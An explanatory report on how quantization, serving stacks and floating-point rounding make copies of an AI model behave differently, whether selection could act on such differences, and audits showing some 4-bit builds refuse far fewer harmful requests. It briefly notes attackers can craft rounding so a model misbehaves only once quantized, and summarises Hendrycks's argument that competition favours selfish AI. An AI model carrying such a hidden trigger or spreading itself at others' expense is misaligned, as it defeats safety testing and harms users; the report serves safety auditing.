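# Unintended differences between copies of an AI model: quantization, serving and numerical error, and whether selection can act on them

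## What copies of a model are, and what selection among them would require

A copy of an AI model is a file of the model's numbers, together with the software and hardware that run it. Two copies of the same model can give different replies to the same request even when nobody meant them to differ, for example because someone compressed one of the files or because the copies run on different machines. In practice, this means that safety tests of the original may not hold for its copies. More speculatively, if people keep some copies and drop others, something like natural selection might act on differences that nobody designed.

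### How a model produces text

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values, and a small chat model has around three billion weights. A company can keep the weights private or release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall the weights once they are public, so the developer cannot control what later users do to the file.

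A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts one token at a time. Hugging Face's guide *Generation with LLMs* describes how the software runs the model on the text so far, adds a token, and runs the model again on the longer text.

At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A separate procedure, decoding, turns those scores into one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random, with a probability that depends on its logit *z* and on a setting called the temperature, *T*:

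p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply can start with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 2. At temperature 1, the formula gives "Sorry" a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it gives 88%, and at 2 it gives 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Sorry" approaches 100%, which is why greedy decoding is usually called "temperature 0". As Sebastian Raschka points out in his explanation of sampling, temperature acts only after the model has produced its logits. It does not change the weights.

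The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits (here 1). When it is very small, a tiny error in the computation can change which token is chosen, even under greedy decoding. The loop then feeds that token back into the model, and everything after it may differ.

### How one model becomes many copies

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with three billion weights takes up about six gigabytes, which is a lot for a phone. People commonly shrink the file by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it can be stored in fewer bits. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), the chat models that people run on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. A 4-bit copy has sixteen possible values per weight and is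 about a quarter of the original file's size.

A model can have more than one 4-bit version. In this report, a "build" is one particular file of weights made from a model. Kaya's study includes three builds that have the same 4-bit storage layout and the same number of bits per weight, but their stored values differ because they were made with different rounding methods. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, audits three widely used families: GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. GGUF is a file format from the llama.cpp project that offers several levels of precision, while AWQ and GPTQ are methods that use sample text to decide how to round. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero to make the model smaller or faster, also produces builds.

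Builds of a model accumulate quickly. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's file, thirteen were quantized builds. Hugging Face encourages this practice in its documentation, which advises model makers to put quantized versions in separate repositories, linked to the original, for users with limited computing power.

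A build runs on a serving stack, which is the software, settings and hardware used to run it. The same build can produce different text on two different stacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a reply can change with the number of requests processed together, the number of graphics processors and the processor version. A user therefore talks to a particular build on a particular stack, and two people who say they use "the same model" may be using different builds on different stacks.

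### Persistent and transient variation

Some of these differences are persistent variation, meaning that they stay with a copy. Suppose that rounding to 4 bits changes the first token of the reply to a certain request from "Sorry" to "Sure". With greedy decoding and a serving stack that always computes the same way, everyone who downloads that build and sends that request will always get the changed reply. The serving stack can also cause persistent variation. The AI company Thinking Machines' 2025 essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a basic calculation may give a different value on another processor or software version, but the same value each time it runs on that processor and version.

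Other differences, called transient variation, arise in a single run and do not carry over to the next. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the result. A user who sends the same request at a busy hour and again at a quiet one may get two different replies for that reason alone, even though the stored weights have not changed. A serving stack has batch invariance if a request gets the same numerical result however many others share its batch.

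The distinction between lasting and momentary variation isn't perfectly sharp. Lacking batch invariance is a lasting property of a serving stack, even though each difference it causes is momentary. And if one stack lowered refusals on average across all levels of load, that average would persist even though individual replies varied. A single pair of differing replies therefore can't show which kind of variation produced them, so the request has to be repeated.

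Neither sort includes the ordinary randomness of sampling. At a temperature above zero, a single copy gives varied replies by design, so researchers studying unintended differences usually switch to greedy decoding to remove that randomness.

Deliberate changes to behaviour are also a separate matter. The main one is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples so that the model does something new or stops doing something old. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation has separate labels for fine-tunes, quantized versions, adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and merges of several models. Quantizing a model is also a decision, but it is done to make the model smaller or faster, and any change in what the model refuses is a by-product. The exception is sabotage. Kaya notes that an attacker can construct the rounding error so that a model behaves well at full precision and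 badly once quantized. This counts as a deliberate change even if the file is labelled as a quantized version.

### The conditions for natural selection

Biologists have long tried to reduce natural selection to a short list of conditions, and the most cited list comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) compares several such lists in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Lewontin's 1980 version requires that members of a species vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. His 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable, which Godfrey-Smith considers more than the process needs. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects the number of offspring by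 then.

Godfrey-Smith's own summary defines evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to:

- variation in the characteristics of its members,
- which causes different rates of reproduction,
- and which their offspring inherit.

Selection acts on a trait only if that trait causes differences in reproduction. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which a useless trait happens to go together with a useful one. Both become more common, but selection has acted only on the useful one. Suppose, similarly, that a 4-bit build of an AI model becomes popular because it fits on a laptop, and that it also happens to refuse fewer requests than the original. Copies that refuse less are now more common, but nobody picked them for that, and an equally small build that refused more would have spread just as well. Users are in the same position whether or not selection acted on refusals,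 at least for a while, but a forecast of what comes next would be quite different.

The other conditions are easier to meet than they may sound. Inheritance requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals picked at random from different generations, so copying can be imperfect. The variation does not have to be random. People can also do the selecting, because Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. But he treats merely removing members of a population as at most a fragment of the evolutionary process, so a company does not start evolution just by withdrawing a bad build.

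It is less obvious what would count as reproduction for a model. One candidate is downloading. A downloaded file is identical to its source, so inheritance is perfect, and if people download some builds faster than others because of how they behave, the conditions for selection already seem to hold in a minimal sense. But downloading only increases the favoured build's share among existing builds, and nothing new appears until someone releases another model. The other candidate is descent, in which a developer makes a later model from an existing one, for instance by fine-tuning it or by training a new model on its replies. Small differences could add up over generations only through descent. Godfrey-Smith does not require this accumulation for a process to count as selection, but most of the reasons for worrying about selection among AI systems depend on it.

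### Hendrycks on selection among AI systems

The best-known version of that worry is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. He restates Lewontin's conditions as variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that AI systems will meet all of them.

On variation, he expects many AI agents rather than one dominant agent, because companies, armies and private users want systems specialised for their own purposes. These agents could differ in their goals, picture of the world and ability to plan.

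Retention means that each version resembles the one before it, and Hendrycks thinks AI easily meets this condition. Developers can copy an earlier system, modify it, or have a new system imitate it. Even a model trained from scratch retains something, since developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. He stresses that retention requires similarity, not reproduction. He compares AI to ideas, which have nothing like chromosomes but can pass from one generation to the next by imitation, without being copied exactly.

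Hendrycks defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates. Useful systems propagate because people adopt and imitate them, and systems that only appear useful may propagate the same way. He argues from this that competition will favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

His retention condition is looser than Godfrey-Smith's inheritance, since Godfrey-Smith has parents and offspring in mind and Hendrycks is content with influence of any kind. The variation is also of another order. Agents with different goals differ far more than a model and its 4-bit copy, and much of that difference is there because somebody wanted it. Even if Hendrycks is right about agents, it doesn't follow that selection can get a grip on rounding error. A very small difference might satisfy every condition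 on paper and still change nothing anyone could notice. (The Price equation, which both authors discuss, expresses the change in a trait's average as a quantity, so that one can ask how much as well as whether.)

### Four questions for the evidence

Applied to unintended differences between copies, the conditions come down to these:

- **How large are the differences?** Without variation there is nothing to select. If the variation is slight, selection can still act in principle, but chance may easily drown it out.
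- **Do they last?** A change that disappears with the next request can't make one copy more popular than another over weeks or months.
- **Does anyone choose by them?** People pick builds for size, speed, price and general quality. For selection on refusal, say, refusal itself has to affect the choice. A user need not measure it, but has to react to it somehow.
- **Do later models inherit them?** If developers always go back to the original 16-bit file to make the next model, whatever was peculiar to the 4-bit build ends with that build. The Granite tree gives a reason to take this seriously: of the eighteen models made directly from IBM's file, Laufer and colleagues found that only two had descendants of their own, and both were fine-tunes. That is a single tree, of course.

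### Why refusal

Most work on safety differences between copies looks at refusal, meaning whether a model declines a harmful request, partly because changes in refusal are easy to miss. Kadadekar describes people screening a quantized model for quality first and testing its safety later, if at all. Kaya says people check that a 4-bit copy is still capable but assume that it refuses the same requests.

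Refusal might also be sensitive to small changes in the weights because it seems to depend on so little. Kaya cites earlier findings that it is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply and depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to its logits. Of the traits that rounding might alter, refusal is also one where it is easy to imagine users preferring one copy to another, since a person whose request has just been refused has a motive to try another copy.

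Refusal is also convenient to measure. With a list of harmful requests and a judge to label the replies, one can compute a refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines, or a compliance rate, the share it fulfils. Kadadekar's judge, a language model, labels each reply as refusal or compliance. Some replies don't fit either label neatly because they open like a refusal and then begin to comply, and Kaya's judge has an extra label for partial compliance.

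Comparing two copies requires both the number of label flips and the shift. A label flip is a change in the outcome for one prompt, such as from refusal to compliance. The shift is the net change in the rate of an outcome over all the prompts. Suppose the original refuses 60 of 100 requests, and its copy complies with eight of those 60 but refuses eight that the original fulfilled. Sixteen labels have flipped, but the refusal rate is still 60%, so the shift is zero. A user looking for a copy that generally refuses less would gain nothing by switching.

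## Theory: how rounding errors change what a model writes

Rounding happens at two stages in a language model. Whoever quantizes the model rounds its weights once, before anyone downloads the file. The hardware then rounds the result of nearly every calculation each time the model runs. Both kinds of rounding error slightly change the logits.

### Rounding the weights

Take a group of weights that run from −0.6 to 0.9. The sixteen values of a 4-bit build, spread evenly over that range, have fifteen gaps between them, so the step from one to the next is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. For any number of bits *b*:

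step: s = (w_max − w_min) / (2^b − 1)

code: q = round((w − w_min) / s)

restored weight: w′ = w_min + s × q

A weight of 0.234 lies 8.34 steps above the bottom of the range. It gets the code 8, which the software reads back as −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, an error of −0.034. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, here 0.05. With 3 bits the step would be 0.21. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark of the social bias that quantization causes, notes that the expected squared error falls about fourfold with each extra bit.

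The file also has to store the scale (the step) and the offset (the lowest value), which are needed to turn the codes back into approximate weights. If each takes 16 bits and a group of 64 weights shares them, they add 32 / 64 = 0.5 bits per weight, so the "4-bit" file uses 4.5 bits per weight. A model with three billion weights then takes up about 1.7 gigabytes, compared with six at 16 bits per weight.

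Bigger groups would save a little more space, but one unusually large weight sets the step for its whole group. A single weight of 6.0 in the example would widen the step from 0.1 to 0.44. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests how far one can compress a model of 421 million parameters that picks one answer from a list. Rounding to 4 bits with a separate scale for every 32 weights changed 11.0% of the model's decisions. Using one scale for each whole matrix changed 74.9%.

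### How GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF choose their values

The simplest quantization method rounds each weight to the nearest level. It treats all weights as equally important, but rounding errors matter more for some weights because the model multiplies them by much larger inputs.

AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most. According to the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), it scales these weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down to match when the model runs. For example, with a rounding step of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2, an error of 0.034. If AWQ first doubles the weight to 0.468 and the step stays the same, the stored value is 0.5. This acts as 0.25 once the input is halved, so the error falls to 0.016.

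GPTQ also uses sample text, but it rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. For example, if it rounds 0.234 to 0.2, it may raise one of the remaining weights slightly to compensate.

Converting a model to the usual GGUF formats doesn't require sample text. The quantizer divides the weights into small blocks, calculates each block's scale (and in some formats an offset) from the weights themselves, and often stores the more sensitive parts of the model with more bits per weight.

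Models quantized by different methods tend to have larger errors on the same texts. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that the two methods' errors on a set of web texts had an average correlation of 0.82.

### Rounding during the computation

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits together with an exponent. Adding a small number to a large one can push the small one's digits off the end, so the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines gives an extreme case:

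(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it to 1e20 (a one followed by twenty zeros). In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

Even with ordinary numbers, rounding can make a total depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each 4 is rounded away. But 1230 + (4 + 4) is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

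Every logit is a long sum of this kind, with 2,048 terms in the small chat model TinyLlama. The order in which the terms are added varies between serving stacks and, unless the stack is batch-invariant, with batch size.

Rounding error also depends on the number format. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has a wider range and fewer significant digits, so its relative rounding error can be eight times as large. BF16 logits between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so the top two tokens sometimes have exactly equal logits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted such ties in up to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, with a median of 1.16% across models and texts.

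Computation and storage errors can be of similar size. *Chinese Decision* (2026) introduces a family of small models that make decisions in a single step. Converting its 4-billion-parameter model to 8 bits changed 10 of 1,200 top choices, and running the 16-bit version on different software also changed 10.

### When an error changes a token

Let the leading token have logit z₁ and the runner-up z₂, so that the margin is m = z₁ − z₂. Rounding adds an error e₁ to the first and e₂ to the second. The runner-up overtakes when

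z₂ + e₂ > z₁ + e₁

which rearranges to

e₂ − e₁ > m

For the runner-up to win, the error has to raise it relative to the leader by more than the margin. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a logit of 3 and "Sure" a logit of 2, so the margin was 1. An error that raises both by 0.8 leaves the margin unchanged. An error that raises "Sure" by 0.6 and lowers "Sorry" by 0.5 raises "Sure" by 1.1 relative to "Sorry", so the reply starts with "Sure" instead. A token further down the list can also win if it overtakes every token above it. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) proves that the leader stays first if every logit moves by less than half the margin.

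To turn this into a probability, one needs an assumption about the errors. The usual one is that e₂ − e₁ follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Then

P(change) = Φ(−m / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie has a 50% chance of changing. A margin of one σ has a 16% chance, and a margin of two σ about 2%.

Near-ties behave roughly like coin tosses. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) quantized two language models that fill in text in parallel instead of from left to right. Where the margin was below 0.1, quantization changed 47% of one model's tokens and 51% of the other's. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score replies for use in training. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the changed decisions had margins below two σ.

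The bell curve worked less well when that study used ordinary chat models as judges. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Some of the decisions that changed had margins of three to five σ, where the formula predicts almost no changes. Large errors are evidently more common in such models than a bell curve predicts.

### How many tokens change

Only tokens with a margin smaller than the error are at risk, and about half the errors push the wrong way. So, for small errors,

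share of tokens changed ≈ ½ × (density of margins near zero) × (average size of e₂ − e₁)

If the density is 0.1 per unit of margin and the average error is 0.2, about 1% of tokens change.

Felicio tested this kind of account on 802 altered copies of 19 models, made by GPTQ, AWQ, pruning, random noise and other means. Felicio gave each copy the same text as its original, so that one changed token could not affect the next. The share of top tokens that changed was close to the average total variation, the amount of probability that moves between tokens. If 3% of the probability moves, roughly 3% of top tokens change. At tokens with small margins, the error narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it. After Felicio adjusted for how far each copy's predictions had moved overall, the method used to alter the copy made little difference to the number of top tokens that changed.

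How often near-ties occur depends on the questions a model is asked. On the kinds of question it was trained for, the model in *Sirius-Tiamat* had a median margin of 5.7, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions. On public benchmark questions, the median margin was 0.7, and the same rounding changed 21.4%. Any measurement of how much quantization changes a model therefore depends partly on the test questions.

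### Does quantization shrink margins?

A different proposal comes from Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat*, they propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

with c usually below one, and that this line predicts how many decisions change in 16 language models. With c = 0.8 and b = 0, a margin of 5 falls to 4 and a margin of 0.5 to 0.4. Shrinkage alone can't change a decision, since the margin stays positive. Decisions change only if b is negative or if individual margins scatter around the line.

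*Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to its own model, using half the test items to predict the other half:

| Bits per weight | c | b | Scatter (standard deviation) | Decisions changed, predicted | Decisions changed, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 4.2% | 5.4% |
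| 3 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 13.7% | 15.3% |

The line predicts the number of changes fairly well, but c stays close to one. In this model, coarser rounding subtracts roughly the same amount from every margin and adds more scatter. The result comes from one small classifier, so it doesn't refute Wu and colleagues on language models, but it suggests that margins don't always shrink proportionally.

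The *Sirius-Tiamat* result also seems to conflict with Felicio's finding that errors widen margins as often as they narrow them. Part of the conflict may come from how the two studies measure margins. Felicio compares the same two tokens before and after rounding. *Sirius-Tiamat* compares the original winner with whichever rival scores highest after rounding, and when there are several rivals, random error is likely to raise the score of at least one.

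The table also shows that the size of the error matters when the number of bits changes. At 8 bits, a changed decision had a smaller original margin than an unchanged one in 99% of pairs. At 3 bits this was true in only 78%, because the errors were large enough to change some decisions with large margins.

### How one change spreads

Because one changed token can alter everything after it, even rare changes add up over a long reply. If each token has a chance *p* of being the first to change, the chance that two replies of *n* tokens diverge somewhere is

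P(diverge) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token has an assumed probability p of 0.001 of being changed by rounding error, about 10% of 100-token replies and 63% of 1,000-token replies diverge. The formula gives every token the same chance of changing, which is unrealistic because many tokens are near-certain and a few are nearly tied with an alternative.

### A test on greedy decoding

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the margin account. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same graphics processor with greedy decoding, once in BF16 and once in FP16, and compared the replies to mathematics and programming problems. Across six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, the two formats produced different text for between 49% and 100% of prompts. Repeated runs in the same format produced identical text, so the differences were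 not due to chance. The 100% figure comes from certain Qwen models that the researchers suspect are numerically unstable because of the precision used in their training, so it is probably weak evidence about ordinary near-ties.

The detailed measurements are on TinyLlama, whose replies diverged on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. The condition for a changed token follows from algebra, so the experiment tested whether the margin or the size of the error separates the replies that diverge from those that don't. Errors in the last layer before the logits were no larger in the diverging replies (1.02, against 1.14 in those that agreed). The margin did separate them, and was typically 0.039 at the point of divergence and 5.7 at comparable points in the replies that agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

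Du and colleagues then tried redoing the final multiplication, which produces the logits, at 32 bits whenever the margin fell below 0.001. This affected about 1% of steps and raised the share of identical replies from 41% to 63%. Recomputing only the top two tokens worked just as well as recomputing the whole vocabulary, as one would expect if the token that overtakes is nearly always the runner-up. In 29 of the diverging replies, the margin never fell low enough to trigger the repair, and they attribute the change in those replies to errors that had built up earlier in the computation.

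The divergences also came earlier than a constant risk per token would imply. If every TinyLlama reply ran to the limit of 256 tokens, 59 divergences in 100 would correspond to a *p* of about 0.0035, and about 16 of them would fall in the first 50 tokens, but 33 did. Either close calls are more common near the start of a reply or many replies ended well before the limit.

These results apply only partly to quantized builds, because more careful arithmetic at the last step can't remove errors stored in the weights. When Du and colleagues rounded every layer to 8 bits, the same repair gained just one percentage point, because errors from the whole model had already reached that step.

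### Changed text and changed disposition

A disposition, such as a tendency to refuse, is a pattern in how a model responds across many requests and wordings. Two replies can differ in nearly every word and still do the same thing. Du and colleagues compared the programs a model wrote for one set of programming problems when run in BF16 and in FP16. Only 26.2% of the pairs had identical text, but on 97.6% of the problems both programs passed their tests or both failed.

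Individual outcomes can also change while the model's general tendencies stay the same. Of 100 mathematics problems, the same model solved 9 only in BF16 and 10 only in FP16, so 19 outcomes changed while its score moved from 27% to 28%. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports the same pattern in a larger sample, where a 4-bit GGUF build of a 27-billion-parameter decision model changed 1,000 decisions (3.2%) with no measurable change in accuracy.

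Rounding errors have fewer chances to change whether a model refuses than to change the text of its reply. If the first five tokens determine whether the model refuses, and each has the assumed 0.001 chance of changing, the refusal decision could change in only 0.5% of replies, even though 63% of 1,000-token replies diverge somewhere. The real chance could be higher for borderline requests, because the model's top two choices for the first tokens are more likely to be nearly tied.

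Rounding errors with no preferred direction can still shift a refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and rounding gives each outcome a 5% chance of flipping. On average the model loses 4.5 refusals and gains 0.5, so its refusal rate falls to 86%. If it had refused 50, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. Under these assumptions, rounding moves any refusal rate towards 50%, because more cases flip away from the more common outcome than towards it.

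However, the assumption of equal risk is doubtful. *QuantiBias* argues that behaviours developers trained directly, such as refusing, have wide margins and survive rounding, whereas a model's reluctance to volunteer a stereotype in open-ended writing has a narrow margin and is lost first. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), a study of quantized models that use software tools, found that quantization mostly made existing mistakes more frequent, with only 0.18% of failures being of a new kind. Both papers suggest that a reply is most likely to change when the original model was already close to responding differently.

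This arithmetic doesn't show which way a particular build will shift. The bell curve treats errors as random, but each build has one fixed set of errors. Kaya found that whether refusals rose or fell depended on the specific errors, not only on their size.

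## Audits of quantized and pruned models

To find out whether a quantized or pruned model refuses more or less often than its original, researchers give both the same harmful prompts and count the refusals. They mostly test models compressed with ordinary tools, not ones that someone has sabotaged to turn harmful once quantized.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), an early broad audit, Hong, Duan and colleagues compressed three language models with five methods and tested them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. The 4-bit versions kept most of the original models' trustworthiness, but pruning half of the weights reduced it considerably. Later audits mostly report similar results for pruning but conflicting results for 4-bit quantization.

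### Kadadekar's audit

Kadadekar asked whether people can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. The audit covers 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models: Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 7B), Mistral 7B and Phi-2. Six of the combinations are baselines, which use the 16-bit original or, if that was unavailable, the most precise build there was. Another 34 are GGUF builds with nominally 2 to 8 bits per weight, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds.

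Each build received 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference text. The safety prompts included plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's refusals. Other safety prompts tested whether the model repeats common falsehoods or shows social bias.

Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its quality fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points:

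| Model | Build | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
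| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Every change in refusal rate is a whole multiple of 1/220, which suggests that Kadadekar scored refusal on 220 prompts. The drop of 12.27 points would then be a net loss of 27 refusals, and the largest drop would be a net loss of 150. Someone choosing builds by quality scores alone would probably have kept all nine.

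Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are on the list. Both 4-bit builds of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together, so a quality test would have caught them. Of the eleven, only the two Qwen 2.5 7B builds had no serious problem.

The GGUF builds did much better at a similar number of bits. The next table gives the largest change in refusal rate for each format, this time as labelled by a language model, along with the number of builds that Kadadekar would reject for use:

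| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate (points) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 5 to 8 bits | 16 | 2.7 | 0 |
| GGUF, 4 bits | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| GGUF, 3 bits | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| GGUF, 2 bits | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

So in this audit, knowing that a model has 4-bit weights says little about whether it still refuses.

Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between quality and safety across the builds of each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. For BERTScore and refusal, it was positive for three models and negative for three.

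The split in signs across models could easily arise by chance. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would have the same sign only 2 times in 64. About 35 of the 36 pairings would therefore be expected to have mixed signs. The result doesn't support using quality as a stand-in for safety, but it doesn't show that better writing really goes with fewer refusals in some models. Each correlation also rests on only a handful of builds.

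### What could explain the largest drops

Random flips can't explain a 68-point drop in refusal rate. Unless most outcomes flip, they move the rate towards 50% but never past it, and a build that lost 68 points refuses at most 32% of the prompts, because no model starts above 100%. By the same reasoning, the AWQ build of Llama 3.2 1B refuses at most 38% and the GPTQ build of Phi-2 at most 45%, so the changes in all three builds were biased towards compliance.

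Rounding alone may not explain the differences between the quantized builds and the 16-bit baselines. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in Ollama and used AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ for the other formats. Programs can differ in how they present a prompt, such as whether they add the markers that show a chat model where the user's turn begins. Without those markers, a model may behave less like a trained assistant. The quality scores give some reason to suspect such a difference. BERTScore rose by more than eight points in both 4-bit builds of Llama 3.2 1B, and one wouldn't expect rounding errors to improve a model's writing that much. This concern would not apply if the 16-bit baselines ran on the same software with the same prompt format.

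The measured drop in refusals also depends on how refusals are counted. Kadadekar used both a program that looks for typical refusal phrases and a language model, Gemma 3 12B, as judge. The drops in the first table seem to come from the phrase matcher, because the largest drops measured with the judge are smaller (51.4 points for GPTQ, compared with 68.2). For the 3-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate measured with the judge changed by at most 8.2 points, under the ten-point threshold. On one build of Mistral 7B, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart.

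To check Gemma's labels, Kadadekar had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. The two models agreed on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten builds changed category. The drops of 50 points or more are therefore unlikely to result from quirks in Gemma's labeling. The check provides weaker support for the categories assigned to builds close to the threshold.

Kadadekar looked for a quicker way to spot dangerous builds, but measurements inside the models helped little. The activation direction associated with refusal hardly changed in any quantized build, even when refusals had fallen sharply (its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means no change).

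The wording of the refusals was more informative. Builds whose refusals began in more varied ways had generally lost more refusals (|r| = 0.78). An index based on four features of this kind flagged all ten builds in the first table and rated 23 of the other 35 as low-risk. But Kadadekar chose the features and thresholds using the same builds, so the index could easily do worse on new ones.

### Smaller and less consistent changes

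Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about 4-bit AWQ. They tested nine models from six families in three versions (16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ), each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six language models judged the replies, of which there were about 322,000.

In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit version fulfilled no more harmful requests than the original, and sometimes fewer. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, which fulfilled 18.5% of harmful requests before quantization and 36.0% after. Quantization and a higher temperature didn't systematically amplify each other's effects.

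Temperature affected individual outcomes more than quantization did. At temperature 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where the average rate of harmful replies changed only a little. A user whose request was just refused may therefore be more likely to get a different response by asking the same copy again than by switching to a quantized one.

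Kadadekar would reject four of five AWQ builds, while Prasad and Pal found no increase in harm in seven of nine models. The two audits used different models and judges, and perhaps different prompts and software, so it's unclear which difference explains the disagreement. At the least, AWQ doesn't always cause large losses of refusal.

The effect of a method also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, compared several methods on 1,067 questions that they had selected because a model would probably decline them. A language model judged whether each reply was safe:

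| Build | Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies | Mistral 7B, safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, didn't reduce Llama's safety but was the least safe 4-bit method for Mistral. Using more bits didn't always make a model safer. AQLM, which stores weights in groups using shared codebooks, kept Llama safer at 2 bits than QuIP# did at 4. In a later version of the paper, Kharinaev and colleagues extended the comparison to 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently safest.

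Five linguists also labelled some of the Llama replies by hand. The share of safe replies was 11.8 points lower in the 2-bit QuIP# build than in the original, but the share of unsafe replies was only 6.1 points higher. Errors such as gibberish rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, which accounts for most of the difference. So when compression badly damages a model, the share of safe replies falls partly because the model can no longer write properly.

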